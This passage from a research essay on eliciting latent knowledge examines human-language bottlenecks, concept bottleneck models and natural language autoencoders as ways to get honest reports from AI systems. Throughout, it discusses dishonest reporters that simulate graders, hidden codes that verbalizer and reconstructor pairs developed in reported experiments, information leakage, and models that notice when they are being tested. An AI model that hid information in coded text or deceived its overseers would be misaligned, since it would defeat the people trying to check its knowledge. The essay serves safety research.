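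There is still no known worst-case solution to ELK in late 2026. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a result that helps explain why. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the model considers most probable. If the people or programs grading the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy with no preference among equally capable systems may produce one that simulates the graders. If the graders make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will simulate the graders. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and they set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

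The theorem assumes that training doesn't favor honest reporters over dishonest ones. It therefore doesn't rule out the design of Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, whose video loss is supposed to favor honesty. But if a hidden code lets a dishonest reporter support equally good forecasts, nothing in training favors the honest one.

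## What does a human-language bottleneck cost, and what have later systems shown?

Besides hidden codes, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar worried that their design might not be competitive. A training method is competitive if it needs only slightly more resources than the ordinary method and produces a system that performs about as well. A penalty on long answers would make this harder because it limits the information that the forecast depends on. They replied that the disadvantage may be small if the reporter can learn a high-level summary of the scene that fits into questions and answers and is enough for good predictions. Their example is the question "is the diamond in the room", answered "yes".

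Whether a summary is enough depends on how much detail the forecast has to get right. Let X be the first half of the video together with the planned actions, Y the second half, and A the answers that the decoder receives. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X, and I(X;Y) is the mutual information between the two. Even an ideal decoder does worse than an ideal predictor with access to X, by

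H(Y|A) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(A;Y) ≥ I(X;Y) − H(A).

Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits of information. If X carries 2,000 bits about Y, most of it about walls and lighting, the decoder falls short by at least 1,980 bits per video, however well it chooses its questions. Most of this loss disappears if every video comes from the same camera in the same vault, because the decoder can learn what the room looks like during training. The authors' reply is therefore plausible for a single building, but much less plausible for a general model of video.

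Blurry forecasts wouldn't matter much in themselves, since people hardly need the decoder once training ends. The more serious risk is that the reporter learns too little. It learns about the world mainly through the decoder's loss, so training does little to improve its understanding of anything the answers can't convey. If the search for plans uses an ordinary, unrestricted predictor, the search may find a plan that exploits something the reporter never learned, so even an honest reporter would give a wrong answer.

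### Alien concepts

In the online discussion of ARC's report, a commenter proposed rewarding a model for being easy to study, as a blunter way to get human concepts. A network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score better than one whose neurons matched nothing familiar. Cotra and Xu replied that the best Bayes net for making predictions could be an incomprehensible one that only unrestricted gradient descent finds. A developer who insisted on human concepts would then get a worse predictor and lose out to one who didn't. The proposal might work in practice if the loss were small and developers coordinated, but ARC wasn't looking for a solution that relied on this.

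The commenter objected that every remedy seems to have such a drawback. For example, a penalty on inconsistent answers pulls the reporter away from a fast, simple human simulator and towards something slower and more complex. The commenter asked why that is better than pulling the model away from foreign concepts.

The answer was that the effect on competitiveness depends on which part needs more compute. In ARC's picture, developers train the predictor as they would have anyway, and the reporter is a small addition. If the predictor takes 100 units of compute to train and the reporter takes 10, doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120, or about 9%. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could deprive it of ideas that make its reasoning far more efficient, and that loss need not be limited to a few per cent. An ELK proposal therefore stays competitive mostly by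 leaving the predictor's training unchanged.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar don't leave the predictor alone, because they build it around the bottleneck. But they require less than the commenter did, since their reporter can use any concepts internally as long as it answers in human ones. According to another reply in the discussion, if the most efficient way of thinking is alien, forcing human concepts would require showing that for any such model there is a comprehensible one with similar complexity and the same behaviour. The bottleneck needs only the weaker assumption that human language can express whatever the reporter has inferred that affects the video. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Krakovna cited against the idea of completely alien concepts, would make this more likely.

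Accepting a large loss in performance wouldn't necessarily make ELK easier to solve. A reader asked whether there was a strategy that ARC believed would solve ELK but that was too expensive to use. The reply was that someone willing to lose capability could train a model to predict what humans would predict instead of what would actually happen. But ARC didn't know of a solution whose only problem was that it needed a lot of computation, and in the worst case it didn't expect a very slow solution to be much easier to find than a fast one.

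### Language between the layers

The same reader suggested making certain layers of a network communicate only in natural language. People would check that the words were relevant, meaningful and concise, and would train AIs to do the same checks on a larger scale. Weaker AIs would paraphrase the text between layers to remove coded messages. The reader expected a big loss of efficiency, though perhaps a much smaller one for extremely capable systems than for the models of the time.

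The reader thought the risk depends on how powerful the parts between the language layers can become. In the most cautious version, each part is at human level or well below. In the riskiest version, a single language layer splits the system in half, which is roughly what Krakovna, Varma and Kumar propose.

The respondent distinguished two ways to train such a system. Developers can optimise each part to carry out a good process and hope that this leads to a good outcome, or they can optimise the language to achieve good outcomes. The respondent thought that training for a good process was safe, even with powerful parts, because people understand what each part is doing. They expected it to limit capability about as much as debate and amplification, two methods in which AIs help people to supervise hard tasks. They considered optimising the language for outcomes "pretty dangerous" by default.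 Each step might make sense to a reader while nobody understood why the steps led to good results, and the words might not function as they appear to.

The bottleneck design tends to optimise the language for outcomes. The video loss rewards any exchange that ends in a good forecast, and nobody checks whether the decoder uses an answer in its ordinary sense. Human labels and penalties on odd language constrain the system, but training otherwise shapes it by its results. The person replying found it scary to start from such a system and add controls like paraphrasing or a tighter bottleneck, and preferred to start from a process people understand and add opaque parts carefully. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar couldn't follow that advice without giving up their main idea, which relies on pressure from the outcome to reward truths that no human judge could check.

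### Models that predict from named concepts

Nobody appears to have published a test of the design, but researchers have trained several kinds of system that force information through human concepts or text. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which human-named concepts apply to an input, then predicts a label from those concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects dots and streaks in a picture of skin and uses them to predict melanoma, so that a doctor can check and correct each concept. Unlike Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's decoder, such a model doesn't choose its questions. People label the concepts in the training data, so the training doesn't require knowledge that people lack.

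Accuracy suffers when the list of concepts is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that a concept bottleneck model may do worse than an unrestricted one if the task depends strongly on concepts outside the known list. Errors can also accumulate. In one of Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmarks, a model checks a completed Sudoku board through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If each concept detector errs independently with probability ε, the chance of rejecting a valid board is

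1 − (1 − ε)²⁷,

which is already about 24% when ε is 1%. The decoder in the 2022 design has some protection against this, since it can ask about the same fact in several ways and learn how far to trust each answer.

Concept bottleneck models can also be more accurate than their concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. If the true concepts allow 80% accuracy and a model reaches 86%, the leakage is six points, which come from other information in the model's concept scores. For example, scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean that a concept is probably present, but the label predictor can use the difference between them.

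In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict the label "male". Such leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly harm performance. The paper measures it by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the model's scores, and checking whether the scores give better predictions. One could check the 2022 design similarly, by training one decoder on true answers and another on the reporter's answers to the same questions, and comparing their forecasts. But this check needs scenes where people know the truth, and a reporter might encode extra information in its answers only in other scenes.

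Giving a model more room to express its concepts tends to increase leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this criticism of concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers to recover some accuracy. It adds that they may be less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models. Rounding every score to "yes" or "no" removes the information in the decimals, much as restricting a reporter to bare answers removes the information in its wording.

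*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that accurate concepts don't rule out leakage. The same is true of agreement with human labels in the 2022 design.

### Predicting text through a few concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the 2022 design by training a bottleneck to support predictions instead of matching labels. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a passage of web text. At each of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), an encoder reduces the model's activations to 16 active concepts chosen from 32,768. A decoder then predicts each of the next 16 tokens from those concepts and the earlier tokens of the continuation. The text supplies the right answers, as the video does in the 2022 design. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions about the language model's beliefs.

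Once pretraining reached 36 million tokens, the decoder could identify the model's assumptions about a user roughly as well as a decoder that read the full activations, but the bottleneck hurt performance on some complex tasks. These results partly support the hope that a short summary can be enough, though the summary here isn't in human language. The encoder learns its own concepts, and an automated system describes them later.

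Those descriptions don't always match the information that the decoder gets from a concept. In one example, the language model had assumed that a user asking about hormones was male. The automated system described two of the relevant active concepts as the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the conversation. A person can guess the connection, but the descriptions were literally false, and the decoder got the information through an association it had learned. Huang and colleagues can trace an answer back to a small set of concepts, which helps people find such associations but doesn't prevent less obvious ones.

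### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use ordinary text as the bottleneck. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer to describe an activation h, and a reconstructor to turn the description back into an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². This setup resembles the most common version of the idea in ARC's prize category, in which the second AI guesses the predictor's activations. The model under study makes its own predictions without the bottleneck, so the method doesn't reduce its abilities.

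Text was a usable but lossy channel. The descriptions preserved 60–80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models, up from 30–40% after an initial stage of training on summaries. Condensing the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered this percentage substantially, so a severe length penalty could hurt performance on this task. Training also required a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

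Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow during training, which is fairly good evidence against a code in the wording. But the text was readable largely because of the initial stage and a penalty for drifting from its style. In early experiments without the initial stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

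A description can also help reconstruction by copying the input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to such methods. It resembles the failure in which the decoder sends the reporter the question "what was the input". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation but no complete copying, though their limit of about 500 tokens prevents that for longer inputs. One test for more than copying uses a model that hints at a secret word without ever writing it, so a verbalizer that names the word can't have copied it from the text.

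The descriptions were less trustworthy than the reconstruction scores might suggest. They included false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false description can contain enough.

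Their argument also applies to some of Anthropic's supporting evidence. The descriptions mentioned being tested more often when Claude was being tested, and less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that only tracked how artificial a prompt seemed would produce the same pattern. The descriptions are still useful, since AI agents equipped with them found the hidden aim of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data, but that result doesn't establish whether any single sentence in them is true.

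*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in descriptions from a released verbalizer for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. If the reconstructor relies on a claim, replacing it with a false alternative should make the reconstruction worse. This happened for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, although the full descriptions allowed good reconstruction. The true share of claims the reconstructor relies on is probably higher, since the same kind of test often missed a topic known to be in the activation. Even so, the overall score depended much more on the gist of a description than on its details.

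Dingeto also built artificial stories and marketplaces in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. One code used a fact the model hadn't yet read, so the activation couldn't contain it, much as ARC had imagined a reporter using the far side of the moon. Paraphrasing wouldn't remove such a code, because a faithful paraphrase repeats the false statement. Replacing the reconstructor with a separately trained one exposed the code. The share of coded statements that the reconstructor relied on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their influence. This supports Cunningham's idea of swapping notes between separately trained AIs, at least as a way to detect codes before the AIs have had time to develop a shared one.

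Descriptions of a model's activations can still reveal knowledge that the model doesn't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the model Qwen3 8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. This is a modest version of eliciting latent knowledge, because the researchers had the correct answers and the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

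More training didn't reliably help. All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved during the first 100 steps, but by step 500 the descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind answers to maths problems, even as reconstruction improved. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final stage made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. The human labels in the 2022 design could have a similar effect if they were weighted too heavily relative to the video loss.

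Dingeto's remedy was to train the model under study with small added predictors that must read chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts easy to decode. In the artificial settings, the private codes disappeared and the model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In Pythia-160M, a small language model, keeping 64 chosen words decodable raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which was within the noise. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, though those runs also gave the added predictors ten times the weight. A new verbalizer then stated the chosen content correctly about 45% of the time, compared with almost never for the unmodified model.

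These results directly measure how much performance drops when a predictor's training is changed, which ARC wanted to avoid. The drop was small for a short list of words. But each fact on the list needs a correct label from outside the model, and people don't have one when a screen hides the theft of the diamond.
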